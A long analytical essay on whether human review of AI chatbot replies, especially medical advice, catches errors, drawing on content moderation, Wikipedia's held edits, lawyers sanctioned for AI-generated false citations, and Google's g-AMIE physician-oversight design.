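The comparison is harsh on the physicians. Specialists or teams would normally handle such difficult cases, according to an objection from TechCrunch reported by the Korean news site iNews24 (2026). EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish any effect on patients. But Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a similar result from an earlier study, also in *Science*, in which an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors, including on cases from a real emergency department.

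A less accurate reviewer can make a system worse by "correcting" answers that were right. Let *s* be the share of sound replies that the reviewer spoils. With a fault rate of *f* and a catch rate of *c*, and assuming that the reviewer properly fixes every fault they catch, the share of replies that go out faulty becomes

*f* × (1 − *c*) + (1 − *f*) × *s*.

Review reduces the number of faulty replies only if

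*c* / *s* > (1 − *f*) / *f*.

For MAI-DxO on the hard cases, *f* is 0.17 and the right-hand side is about 5. To do net good, a reviewer would have to be about five times as likely to fix a wrong diagnosis as to spoil a right one. For the health chatbot, with a fault rate of 1 in 100, the ratio is 99. A reviewer who catches 60% of its faults does net harm by this count if they spoil more than about 1 sound reply in 165. The limit is about 1 in 300 with the one-third catch rate from the physicians' simulation.

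Suppose a generalist overruled MAI-DxO whenever the two disagreed. If their mistakes were unrelated, then in 100 hard cases the generalist would fix about 6 of the system's 17 errors and overturn about 53 of its 83 correct diagnoses. That would leave 36 correct answers, the same number the generalist would get alone. A reviewer has to know when to defer to add anything, and people seem to be bad at this.

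*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 randomised trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to a language model and 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model on its own scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The trial didn't test review, because the physicians were consulting a chatbot rather than approving its answers. But it shows that they benefited little from access to a model that did better on its own.

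The pattern extends beyond medicine. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments in a 2024 meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better on its own. The combination tended to beat both when the human was more accurate than the AI, but adding the human tended to lower performance when the AI was more accurate. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved choosing between options, and results were more favourable for tasks that involved creating content. Rewriting a reply is closer to creating content than approving one is, so a reviewer who edits replies may contribute more than one who only approves or rejects them.

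The inequality also counts every fault equally, which a hospital shouldn't. A reviewer who makes ten sound replies clumsier but stops one that would have sent a heart attack patient to bed has done something valuable. A reviewer who doubts a reply can also hold it back and ask the patient a question, or pass the case to a specialist, instead of substituting their own answer. A mistaken objection then delays the reply but doesn't make it less accurate.

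A reviewer can also be useful without being the better diagnostician. A pharmacist can check the chatbot's dose against the patient's kidney results without being able to diagnose the illness. The transcriptionists knew less medicine than the physicians whose notes they corrected, but they removed nine-tenths of the serious errors because they had the recording to check against.

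## What content moderation shows

Doctors who answer portal messages handle perhaps dozens a day, while social media platforms handle volumes closer to a busy chatbot's. For about two decades, these platforms have had to choose between checking posts before they appear and removing the worst ones afterwards, and nearly all the large platforms have chosen to remove them afterwards.

### Before or after posting

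*The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation* (Tran, Champion and colleagues, 2022) describes the drawbacks of moderating posts before and after publication. Checking posts first keeps harmful material out of sight, but it takes up moderators' time, and contributors who have to wait may lose interest. Removing harmful posts after publication lets people talk in real time, but other users may see those posts before they are removed.

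Social networks mainly offer conversation, which is hard to sustain when every remark waits an hour for approval. This delay and the risk of a growing backlog pushed large platforms towards removing posts after publication. The law made that choice safer, since a platform in the EU generally isn't liable for illegal posts it doesn't know about, provided it acts quickly once it does. Review before publication is still used where volumes are small or mistakes have serious consequences, as on moderated mailing lists and many news sites.

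Even platforms that remove afterwards use software to screen material at upload. What they gave up was having people check it first.

### One post in the queue

Suppose someone uploads a video telling diabetics to stop taking insulin. A viewer reports it or a classifier flags it, and it joins a queue. The video usually stays visible until a moderator acts. The moderator sees the video and the reason for the report, then picks the rule it breaks or marks it as acceptable. Later an auditor rechecks a sample of the moderator's decisions.

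It is hard to find out how long a moderator spends on each item. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish the median time they take to act on notices of illegal content, but that figure includes time in the queue. Social Media Today reports that TikTok reviews 88.7% of the content users flag within 24 hours, so about one item in nine waits longer than a day.

The best-known figures on individual moderation decisions are now dated. Press accounts from 2017 to 2019 described Facebook moderators who spent roughly 10 to 30 seconds on a post, handled several hundred a day, and had to reach 95% accuracy, as judged by their auditors. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg acknowledged that for some types of content the company's reviewers made the wrong decision more than one time in ten.

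When an audit is small, moderators who are accurate enough to meet a 95% target can often miss it by chance. If an auditor rechecks 50 decisions a week, a moderator who is right exactly 95% of the time will make three or more mistakes in the sample, and so miss the target, in about 46% of weeks. This gives moderators a good reason to guess what the auditor would decide, which may differ from what they think of the post.

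Shopifreaks' *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026) puts the number of TikTok's human moderators for the EU at 3,738, down from 6,354 in October 2024. TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026. If those moderators had made every removal themselves, working 40-hour weeks, they would have had just over two minutes for each and no time to review the posts they left up. Software presumably made most of the removals.

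### What appeals reveal about accuracy

The DSA gives users the right to contest a platform's decision. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users have appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own procedures, and the platforms have reversed 30% of them.

The 30% reversal rate doesn't measure how often platforms make mistakes, because people choose which decisions to appeal. Suppose a platform makes 1,000 decisions and gets 50 wrong, an error rate of 5%. If people appeal half of the wrong decisions and 6% of the correct ones, the platform receives 82 appeals and should reverse 25 of them, or about 30%. A platform that got 200 wrong could have the same reversal rate if people appealed more of its correct decisions. The 165 million decisions also include some that software made alone, so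 the reversal rate doesn't measure the accuracy of human moderators separately.

Independent bodies hear some of the disputes that remain. In the first half of 2025, they reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026 (Davies, 2026), the period covered by its *Transparency Report* (2026).

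The centre also hears complaints about posts that a platform left up, which are a closer parallel to a reviewer passing a faulty reply. In more than 1,400 cases where platforms had refused to take down posts reported as hate speech, the centre overturned 70% of the decisions. The rates ranged from 58% for YouTube to 83% for TikTok, according to Courthouse News. Here too, the sample includes only complaints from people who felt strongly enough to go to an outside body, and reasonable people disagree about what counts as hate speech.

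### When software suggests the verdict

A moderator may see a classifier's score or suggested label beside the post. There appear to be no published figures on how often working moderators agree with the suggestion, or how often they agree when it is wrong. The closest figures are from other fields, such as those on the radiologists who followed a false rating.

Those figures may not carry over. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, but notes that its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. *Power Echoes* (2026), a study of bias in moderation, describes how heavy workloads impair moderators' attention and judgment, and how moderators may focus on certain kinds of violation and become less sensitive to others. This gives some grounds for pessimism, because moderators in that state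 seem likely to welcome a ready-made answer.

It is also harder to establish that a moderation suggestion is wrong than that a drug dose is. *Venire* (2024) cites findings that volunteer moderators disagree at "modest, but concerning rates", and that a single person usually decides because teams lack the resources for anything else. Its system predicts which cases moderators are likely to disagree about so that a panel can review them. If two competent moderators would disagree about a post, one moderator's agreement with the machine is weak evidence that the suggestion was right.

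In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022), moderators instead decide in advance which classes of posts to trust the model on. Because they make this judgment once per class, they aren't swayed by a suggested answer on each post. But if they trust the model on the wrong class, the mistake is repeated on every post in it.

### Wikipedia's held edits

Wikipedia ran the largest well-documented trial of human review before release. In 2008 its German edition began using Flagged Revisions, software that holds back edits by new or unregistered contributors until a trusted volunteer approves them. Until then, readers see the last approved version. Edits by contributors with a long enough record appear without review; on German Wikipedia this requires at least 300 edits, 30 with comments. After a year's trial the German community voted 905 to 362 to keep the system, and about two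 dozen other language editions adopted it.

Tran and colleagues (2022) compared 17 editions in the year before and the year after the change. They counted an edit as bad if readers could see it and someone later undid it. The monthly number of bad edits fell by 1.27 standard deviations overall and by almost 1.8 among unregistered contributors, which is a very large effect. The feared side effects were mostly small. Unregistered contributors may have edited less, and newcomers were slightly less likely to return. The quality of what people submitted didn't clearly change, so the system seems to have hidden vandalism without discouraging it.

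This is probably the best result anywhere for holding text until a person has read it. However, the study could not count a plausible falsehood as a failure if a reviewer approved it and nobody ever undid it.

Reviewers often weren't looking for falsehoods. *Challenges in restructuring community-based moderation* (Tran, Take and colleagues, 2024) draws on 67 documents, many of them long community discussions, and on interviews with seven people who had used the system or knew it well. Contributors never settled whether approval meant that an edit was accurate or only that it wasn't obvious vandalism. One English Wikipedia user asked whether a reviewer had to track down an offline book cited as a source, since a vandal might have invented it. Some volunteers checked every change to the few pages they cared about, while others skimmed changes to hundreds or thousands of pages. The skimmers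 would catch a page replaced with obscenities but would probably miss a wrong date.

The delays varied enormously. The 2024 study collected figures on pages that had edits awaiting review, including these:

| Wikipedia edition | Median wait | Average wait | Longest 5% had waited at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 2 hours | 10 hours | 1 day |
| Polish | 2 hours | 10 hours | 43 hours |
| Hungarian | 4 hours | 26 hours | 5 days |
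| Russian | 14 days | 20 days | 31 days |
| Ukrainian | 27 days | 62 days | 170 days |

A snapshot of a queue catches slow items more often than quick ones, so a typical edit may wait less than this. Even so, the median wait on Russian Wikipedia was more than 150 times as long as on German Wikipedia, which had about eight times as many people with review rights (19,994 compared with 2,422). The two editions also differ in traffic and in how active their reviewers are, but queueing theory predicts that waits grow disproportionately once a team falls behind.

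While an edit waits in the backlog, any later edit made on top of it also stays hidden, even one by a trusted contributor. The public version of the article therefore falls further behind the latest one. Holding a chatbot reply for review would similarly delay the turns after it.

Some small editions stopped hiding unreviewed edits and instead showed readers the newest version with a notice that nobody had reviewed it, which is roughly what California requires of a clinic's chatbot. Tran and colleagues point out that showing these edits made vandalism visible again and removed nearly all of the system's benefit.

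English Wikipedia never applied the system to everything. In 2009 its community concluded that it didn't have enough volunteers to check edits to hundreds of thousands of articles. After eight years of polls and trials, it had settled on holding edits only on selected pages, mostly ones that vandals had attacked repeatedly. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the sites, stopped installing the software on new ones in 2017 because of technical problems, staffing costs and a belief that it was driving contributors away. One interviewee looked for numbers to support that belief and found none. When Hungarian Wikipedia temporarily switched the system off to see whether more people would stay, its administrators noticed no effect.

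Review before release worked on Wikipedia, where thousands of volunteers did it and the faults were easy to see. But German Wikipedia's two-hour wait would still be far too long for someone asking a conversational AI about ibuprofen.

### Stack Overflow's test items

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, also relies on volunteer reviewers. Edits that new users suggest to existing posts have to wait for approval. Most new questions and answers appear immediately, and volunteers review the doubtful ones afterwards, so only some of the reviewing happens before release.

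The site awards badges for reviewing, and some volunteers habitually approved whatever came up. Other users called them robo-reviewers. The company responded by mixing audits, which are posts with a known right answer, in with the real ones. A reviewer who gets one wrong sees a message explaining that it was a test. In the worst cases, the site suspends the reviewer's access to the queues, for longer each time.

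These audits use the planted-fault method daily on human reviewers, with real consequences, and they did expose people who weren't reading. It is less clear whether those people then read more carefully. When a user asked in 2014 for evidence that audits reformed anyone, one reply correctly noted that suspended reviewers at least couldn't make bad reviews.

The test items also caused problems. Chris S, a moderator on Server Fault, a sister site for system administrators, wrote that reviewers passed most kinds of audit easily but failed more than half the time in some areas. Many of those items could reasonably have been judged either way. Software had picked them, and in several queues the "correct" answer was whatever a moderator had once done with the post, so a careful reviewer could fail by disagreeing with one person's old decision.

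A hospital that planted faults in its chatbot's review queue would run into the same difficulty. Clinicians would disagree about some faults subtler than a tenfold overdose, so several would need to agree on each item before the hospital counted it against a reviewer. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the planted faults, since Stack Overflow's users asked what they should do when a test was obvious.

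### Live video

Of the content that platforms moderate, livestreams are the most like a voice assistant, because the audience hears the words as the speaker says them. On 15 March 2019 a gunman attacked mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack on Facebook. Rosen gives the company's account in *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack*. The broadcast lasted 17 minutes and was viewed fewer than 200 times while live. Facebook's detection software didn't recognise the video, and the first user report arrived 12 minutes after the broadcast ended.

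Business Insider notes challenges to Facebook's claim that nobody reported the video earlier. Facebook did not treat the report it did receive as urgent. It prioritized reports about videos that were still live, and about recently ended ones only if the report mentioned suicide. This report gave a different reason, so it went through slower procedures.

Television stations deal with the risk by broadcasting a few seconds behind events. The Media Online (2019) published an argument that Facebook should do the same, but with a longer delay, perhaps a few minutes, because its audience would have to do the checking. Facebook refused. Rosen objected that there were millions of broadcasts a day, and that a delay would also hold up the user reports that bring in the police. Zuckerberg objected that viewers comment as they watch, so a delay would "fundamentally break what livestreaming is for people"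 (Fiegerman, 2019, *Mark Zuckerberg Says Facebook Won’t Delay Livestreams After New Zealand Massacre*).

The point about reports holds only if viewers do the checking. If staff watched during the delay, as at a television station, they would be the first to see an attack and could stop it. But Facebook had too few reviewers to do this. If there were two million broadcasts a day and each lasted ten minutes, nearly 14,000 people would have to be watching at every moment. It had about 15,000 content reviewers in total, enough to keep roughly 3,600 on duty around the clock.

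The remaining option is to supervise the few flagged streams live. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, proposed in June 2025 that services with livestreaming should have human moderators available at all times to act on streams in real time. A moderator would still depend on a person or program noticing the stream first.

### Where the comparison with chatbots fails

A platform doesn't write its users' posts and has little control over how many are harmful. A chatbot's operator can lower the fault rate before review by retraining the model, changing its instructions or keeping it off certain subjects. Holding back a chatbot's reply also offends no author, but it leaves the user waiting, and unlike Wikipedia's readers, the user has no earlier approved version to read in the meantime.

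Posts also persist and spread, which makes late removal worthwhile. People viewed the original Christchurch video about 4,000 times before Facebook removed it, so taking it down the moment the broadcast ended would have prevented about 95% of those views. Over the next day, Facebook blocked more than 1.2 million copies at upload and removed about 300,000 more after they had appeared. A chatbot's reply has one reader, who has usually finished it within a minute. Withdrawing it after that prevents no views, though a quick correction may still help. The platforms' case for removing content after release is therefore much weaker for a chatbot giving medical advice.

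Moderators have advantages that a chatbot's reviewers would lack. Posts have usually been flagged before moderators see them, so faults are common in the queue and moderators expect to find them. A reviewer who reads every reply from a good model would rarely see a fault, and so would be more likely to miss one. Moderators also mostly apply their platform's rules to the content in front of them. In the first half of 2025, platforms made 99% of their moderation decisions to enforce their own terms, rather than to remove material reported as illegal. A reviewer checking whether a chatbot has given the right dose for a patient would need information that isn't in the reply.

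Finally, strangers read public posts, and some of them will notice errors and complain. A chatbot conversation is private, so it is up to the user to report a bad answer. But a user who has been wrongly told that their chest tightness is probably anxiety has no reason to report the answer.

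## What a signature adds: responsibility, restraint and blame

If the user whose chest tightness the chatbot attributed to anxiety later has a heart attack, they will probably want to know who is answerable for the advice. If a clinician approved it, they can at least be given a name. Review might therefore be worth having even if it catches few faults. Its defenders can also argue that it holds back services that shouldn't respond in real time, or that reviewers' corrections improve later replies.

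*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine reasons for putting a person into an automated decision, from correcting errors to preserving jobs. It criticizes lawmakers for rarely stating which reason they mean, which makes it impossible to judge whether the person is doing any good.

### Someone to answer for the advice

The argument from responsibility runs roughly as follows.

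1. People who suffer from bad advice should be able to hold someone to account for it.
2. A language model cannot pay compensation or lose a licence.
3. A professional who approves the model's reply can do both.
4. So a professional's approval protects the user, even if the professional catches few faults.

This leaves out the company that runs the chatbot. In November 2022, after their grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that they could claim the discount up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. Another page on the site ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two flights and applied for the discount, but the airline wouldn't pay.

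Rivers (2024) decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small claim before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held the company responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. Air Canada had to pay Moffatt C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages, even though no employee had approved the chatbot's reply.

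The ruling comes from a tribunal, not a court, as Business Law Today points out. Air Canada also relied on contract terms that it never submitted, so a company that submitted its terms might have done better. Moffatt won because Air Canada had not taken reasonable care, so an operator that had might owe nothing. It could perhaps cite a clinician's approval as proof of that care, and the signature would then weaken the user's claim.

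A signature does add a person who could lose a professional licence. The user may be able to make a claim against that person as well as the company, and the fear of losing the licence may make the signer read more carefully. American courts have recently tested how well that fear works.

### Two signatures, eight false citations

Under Rule 11 of the US federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law and the facts. In November 2025, two lawyers for an online retailer signed a motion containing at least eight false citations generated by AI. The court's staff caught them. Judge Kearney (2026) wrote in *Lifetime Well LLC v. ibspot.com Inc* that the local lawyer hadn't read the cases: "He simply signed his name." The lead lawyer, from New York, had told a new law clerk to double-check the citations but did not check them herself, and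 she later fired the clerk.

Kearney held that a signing lawyer is the "final auditor" of a filing and can't delegate that duty. The lead lawyer had to pay $4,000, according to Mealey's *Lawyer Hit With $4,000 Sanction For AI's Fake Cites* (2026), while the local lawyer paid nothing.

The lawyers had an easier review to do than a chatbot's reviewers would. Anyone with a legal database can look up a citation in a minute or two and usually tell whether the case exists. Neither lawyer looked up the citations, even though they had three business days and their professional standing was at stake.

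Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026), a company's running list of such cases, uses a public database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin to count American decisions involving a lawyer. It lists 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to 10 October. At that pace, 2026 would end with about 465, a little more than double the 2025 total. The figures leave out false citations that signers found and removed, and lawyers have probably used AI more each year, so the threat of sanctions may well prevent many errors. But some signers still don't check. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog, quotes a ruling on a lawyer of nearly 40 years' standing who could give no valid reason for not verifying his citations. He asked for a penalty of no more than $950 because he had already paid over $73,000 in sanctions.

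Courts also divide the blame in different ways. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware magistrate judge found three lawyers in breach but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third had received the filing at the last minute and took responsibility anyway. In a case Kearney cites, the lawyer who drafted with ChatGPT paid $3,000, while the co-counsel who signed without the usual checks paid $10,000.

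Such penalties don't usually compensate the client. Kearney directed the $4,000 to an organisation for intellectual property lawyers. In another trademark case, *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, the judge entered a default judgment as punishment for false citations, according to the New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage*. The client therefore lost because of its lawyer's conduct. The signature helps a client sue a careless lawyer, but that means a second lawsuit.

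The best evidence for the responsibility argument comes from the local lawyer in Kearney's case. After having to answer for a filing, he arranged to receive future drafts at least 48 hours before the deadline, with copies of every authority they cite, so that he would have the time and information a real review needs. A clinician who had to answer for a chatbot's replies might likewise refuse to approve one every minute, if they could afford to lose the job.

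### Blame without control

Crootof and colleagues accept that holding the human responsible can be fair, provided that person has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. The lawyers had all four, but a chatbot's reviewer would often lack at least one.

Each of the health chatbot's 185 reviewers handles about 54 replies an hour. If 1 in 100 replies is faulty and a reviewer catches 60% of those, the reviewer approves a faulty reply roughly every five hours, or eight or nine in a 40-hour week. With the one-third catch rate from the physicians' simulation, it would be about 14 a week. The operator chose the model, the staffing and the pace, but the log records only that the reviewer had the faulty text on screen and approved it.

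*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) gives this problem its best-known name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A stuck valve let cooling water drain away. The control room lacked a direct indicator of the water level, and the operators, misled by other readings, shut off the emergency pumps. Less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. Yet the plant's managers had known for weeks about problems with the pipe where the accident began, and had chosen not to shut the reactor down.

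In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software misclassified her, and the car's built-in automatic braking was off while Uber's software was driving. Press coverage soon turned to the safety driver, who had been looking down. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors brought no charges against Uber.

Elish describes how the public assigns blame, not legal liability, and does not claim that operators are always blamed. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses. The lawsuits targeted the manufacturer and the press blamed the computer, partly because the technicians couldn't have known that the machine had malfunctioned. A chatbot's reviewer is less likely to escape blame, because the wrong dose is visible in the text afterwards.

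*Humans Outside the Loop* therefore proposes moving liability from the person who checks the output to the organisations that build and deploy the system. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that the law should assign responsibility according to how much each arrangement lets the human do, and avoid "scapegoating". For ordinary chatbots this may not require much new law, since Rivers reached much the same result under existing negligence law.

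### Whether weak review is worse than none

Review that catches few faults may also make people too comfortable with a bad system. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills and guidance documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 stress human discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that people mostly can't do the checking these policies expect, and that the policies therefore give false reassurance and shift blame from the leaders who chose the system to the staff who operate it.

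Green describes how Detroit police arrested an innocent man after a false match from facial recognition software. The companies behind the software and the police chief all blamed the officers. The chief said the technology hadn't failed and the investigation had been "sloppy", though by his own account the software was wrong 96% of the time. The officers should have checked more carefully, but the chief's department had decided to rely on software that was so often wrong.

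Defenders of oversight rules can point to Michigan, where a system called MIDAS accused people of unemployment benefit fraud. Crootof and colleagues report that 93% of its accusations were wrong when no human was involved, compared with 44% when a human reviewed them. If the two sets of cases were alike, review spared most of the people whom the software would have wrongly accused. Without review, 93 of every 100 accusations would have been false and 7 correct. If reviewers kept all 7 correct ones, they must have rejected all but five or six of the 93 false ones to bring the false share down to 44%. But the cases may not have been alike, and a 44% error rate is still terrible. Someone who shares Green's view would add that the state should have switched MIDAS off.

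Another reply is that much of Green's evidence concerns predictions, such as a score for how likely a defendant is to reoffend. A judge has nothing to check such a score against, whereas a pharmacist can compare the dose a chatbot gives with a drug reference. Green's conclusions may therefore be too pessimistic about human review of answers that restate a source, though probably not about review of a diagnosis.

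A third defence is that review shows respect for patients, who may want a person to consider their case, whatever the effect on accuracy. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved. But this defence supports review only if the reviewer reads the reply. A signature like those on Cigna's denials would mislead the patient into thinking a person had considered their case.

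The two sides are closer than they look. Green does not want to remove the humans, and considers it an open question how much help better design could give them. Under Green's proposal, an agency would have to show that its staff can oversee an algorithm effectively before adopting it, and the public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. For the health chatbot, that would mean measuring the reviewers' catch rate before launch and publishing it. Defenders who believe review works have little reason to object.

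### Slowness as the purpose

Some supporters of review would concede that it can't keep up with a chatbot and say that this is exactly why they want it. Their reasoning is:

1. In some fields, wrong advice can do so much harm that nobody should receive advice without a competent person's check.
2. Competent people can't check replies as fast as a chatbot produces them.
3. So chatbots should not answer in real time in those fields.

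Crootof and colleagues call this a friction role. They suggest, for example, that regulators could slow high-frequency trading by requiring a human to approve each trade.

An operator can obey a review rule and keep its speed by telling its reviewers to read faster. A rule that only requires review therefore burdens conscientious operators and leaves the market to careless ones. A limit on how many replies each reviewer can approve would work better. If the limit were 20 an hour, an operator with ten reviewers on duty could send at most 200 replies an hour, however many users were waiting.

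A ban would be even simpler than a cap, and Illinois chose one for AI therapy. Green similarly argues that if officials don't trust an algorithm without frequent human overrides, they should improve it or stop using it. But a ban would also close the small hospital service whose two pharmacists can check all 20 of its replies an hour. A cap lets that service continue and stops only those that produce more replies than their reviewers can check. However, a cap doesn't loosen as the model improves, so a chatbot that is wrong once in 100,000 replies needs as many reviewers as one that is wrong once in 100.

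### What people lose by waiting

Withholding replies protects users who would have received faulty ones but harms those who would have received sound ones. There appear to be no published figures on how many people a review rule has left without an answer, so any comparison has to be hypothetical.

Let *h* be the average harm that a faulty reply does, *b* the average benefit of a sound one, and *u* the share of users with no equally good source to turn to. If *f* is the fault rate, closing the chatbot does more good than harm only if

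*f* × *h* > (1 − *f*) × *u* × *b*.

If 1 in 100 replies is faulty and users have no other source, restraint is justified only when a faulty reply does more than 99 times as much harm as a sound reply does good. If nine in ten users could ask a pharmacist instead, that threshold falls to about 10. A ratio above 10 seems plausible for doses of a blood thinner, where a mistake can kill and a sound answer often just confirms the label. It seems much less plausible for questions about a cold remedy. At a fault rate of 1 in 1,000, both thresholds are about ten times higher, so the case for restraint weakens as models improve.

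The inequality also overstates the benefit of restraint, because it leaves out the bad advice that people who avoid the chatbot's faulty replies may get elsewhere. Many would presumably ask ChatGPT or Claude the same question, and no clinician would read the answer. Others would see a doctor, who may be less accurate than the best systems on a hard diagnosis. Losing the chatbot would also hurt some people more than others. Someone with a good family doctor can wait until morning, but for someone without one, or with a sick child at two in the morning, the chatbot may be the only source of advice.

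A late answer usually does less harm than no answer. Waiting an hour makes almost no difference to someone asking about vaccines for next month's trip, but it could seriously harm someone with chest pain, even if the reviewer eventually approves a reply telling them to call an ambulance. An operator could reduce that risk by immediately showing a fixed, pre-approved message that lists the emergency signs while the reviewer reads the rest of the reply.

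### Corrections that improve the system

A reviewer's correction can also help people who haven't asked their question yet. For this to work, reviewers have to find some of the faults and record what was wrong, and the operator has to change the system in response. They don't need to find most of the faults, because many faults recur. If the same mistake appears in ten replies and each reviewer has a one-third chance of noticing it, the chance that at least one of them does is

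1 − (2/3)¹⁰,

or about 98%, assuming that their misses are independent.

They won't be independent when hardly any reviewer thinks of the fault, such as the question about pregnancy that the AI draft in Dartmouth's example left out. Nobody records those faults, so the system keeps making them. Clinicians' edits also mix corrections with personal taste, so an operator that trains on all of them may mostly teach the model to write like its reviewers. When the training does work, faults become rarer, which tends to make reviewers miss a larger share of those that remain.

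Air Canada learned of its chatbot's mistake from a customer, Moffatt, who sent the airline a screenshot of the reply in February 2023, nearly three months after receiving it. A representative conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the company had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. An employee could have found the contradiction much earlier by comparing a few of the chatbot's answers with the bereavement page, even after customers had read those answers.

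## Keeping a person on every conversation

Employees who check a chatbot's answers after customers have read them, as Air Canada's staff could have done, will see only some of the answers. Three medical projects had a clinician oversee every conversation without making the user wait for approval at each turn. Google first held back only the advice for review, and in a later project had a physician watch the chat live. The French company Alan had a doctor read each message shortly after the patient did. An operator could also have clinicians approve answers to likely questions before anyone asks them.

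### Holding back only the advice

In July 2025 Google published a design that splits a medical consultation in two. The chatbot questions the patient in real time, while anything that counts as advice waits for a physician. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, call the system g-AMIE. It is a restricted version of AMIE, Google's research chatbot for medical consultations. A consultation goes like this:

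1. The patient types a complaint, and g-AMIE asks about symptoms, medical history, medicines and family. Once it has a provisional list of diagnoses, it asks further questions to tell them apart.
2. Before each reply goes out, a second program checks it for advice about this particular patient. If it finds any, it rewrites the reply, with a limit of three attempts.
3. g-AMIE summarises what the patient has told it, asks for corrections, and explains that a physician will see the transcript.
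4. It writes a note for the physician with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient.
5. The physician reads the note and the draft beside the transcript, edits them, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

Vedadi and colleagues define advice broadly, to include any diagnosis fitted to the patient and any recommended treatment, test, referral or change of habits. Anthropic draws a similar line between general information and individual recommendations, so this design would probably satisfy its review clause. But telling the user with the tight chest to call an ambulance seems to count as advice under this definition, so an operator would need an exception for emergencies or a fixed message listing the warning signs.

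Google tested the design with actors playing patients in 60 written scenarios. The actors played each scenario once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The human interviewers also had to withhold advice. More experienced physicians then reviewed the notes and draft messages without knowing who had done the interview, and an independent panel of physicians rated the results.

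The raters found 90% of g-AMIE's consultations free of individual advice. The nurse practitioners and physician assistants did about as well (91.7%), but the physicians managed only 71.7%, perhaps because they are used to telling patients what they think. None of g-AMIE's replies definitely contained advice. A typical borderline case was a suggestion that a patient keep a more detailed log of blood pressure readings. Raters can easily disagree about such cases, and only one rater judged each consultation.

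The remaining 10% still matters, because during the interview only the checking program can keep unreviewed advice from reaching the patient. At the same rate, about 100 of the health chatbot's thousand conversations an hour would contain something a physician might call advice.

The overseeing physicians accepted g-AMIE's message to the patient, with or without edits, in 93.3% of the scenarios. They spent about 40% less time on each case than physicians spent on full typed consultations in an earlier AMIE study. That saving is approximate, because the two studies used different clinicians and a typed consultation may take longer than a spoken one. In interviews, the overseers described editing g-AMIE's long notes as mentally demanding.

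A 40% time saving doesn't greatly reduce the number of reviewers. If a full typed consultation takes 15 minutes, a review takes nine, and a thousand conversations an hour would need 150 physicians. Reviewing every reply at a minute each would need 167. The main gain is that the user waits once, at the end, and can do something else in the meantime.

The physicians' edits made the diagnoses more accurate in only four of the 60 scenarios and less accurate in 13. In the other 43, accuracy did not change. When the same group of overseers edited notes by early-career physicians, the diagnoses improved in 12 of the 60 scenarios, and when they edited notes by nurse practitioners and physician assistants, the diagnoses improved in ten.

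That is roughly what one would expect when the reviewer is less accurate than the system. In an automated comparison with the scenarios' known answers, g-AMIE ranked the correct diagnosis first in 81.7% of cases, while the early-career physicians did so in 53.3%. Vedadi and colleagues add that some of the difference could be regression to the mean, since an unusually good draft has more room to worsen than to improve.

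The overseers seem to have done better at checking facts. One of g-AMIE's notes left out a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. Vedadi and colleagues report that overseers consistently corrected notes that misstated what the patient had said. They could compare the note with the transcript, much as the transcriptionists compared dictated notes with the recording. Their edits also tended to improve the follow-up instructions but made the choice of tests worse.

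Independent raters nevertheless judged that the overseers had failed to edit the patient's message appropriately in 43.3% of cases. The trial's design may explain some of these failures. The overseers had no training for the task and could only send the message or request a follow-up, though several wanted to phone the patient, order a blood test or arrange emergency care. Raters and overseers may also have disagreed about what makes a good message, as clinicians did in the Dartmouth study.

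The whole trial was a simulation, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded it. But Vedadi and colleagues describe a similar division of work already in use at K Health, a virtual clinic where a chatbot interviews the patient and suggests diagnoses and treatments. A clinician reviews the transcript and deals with the patient, and the clinic issues no prescription without a physician's review.

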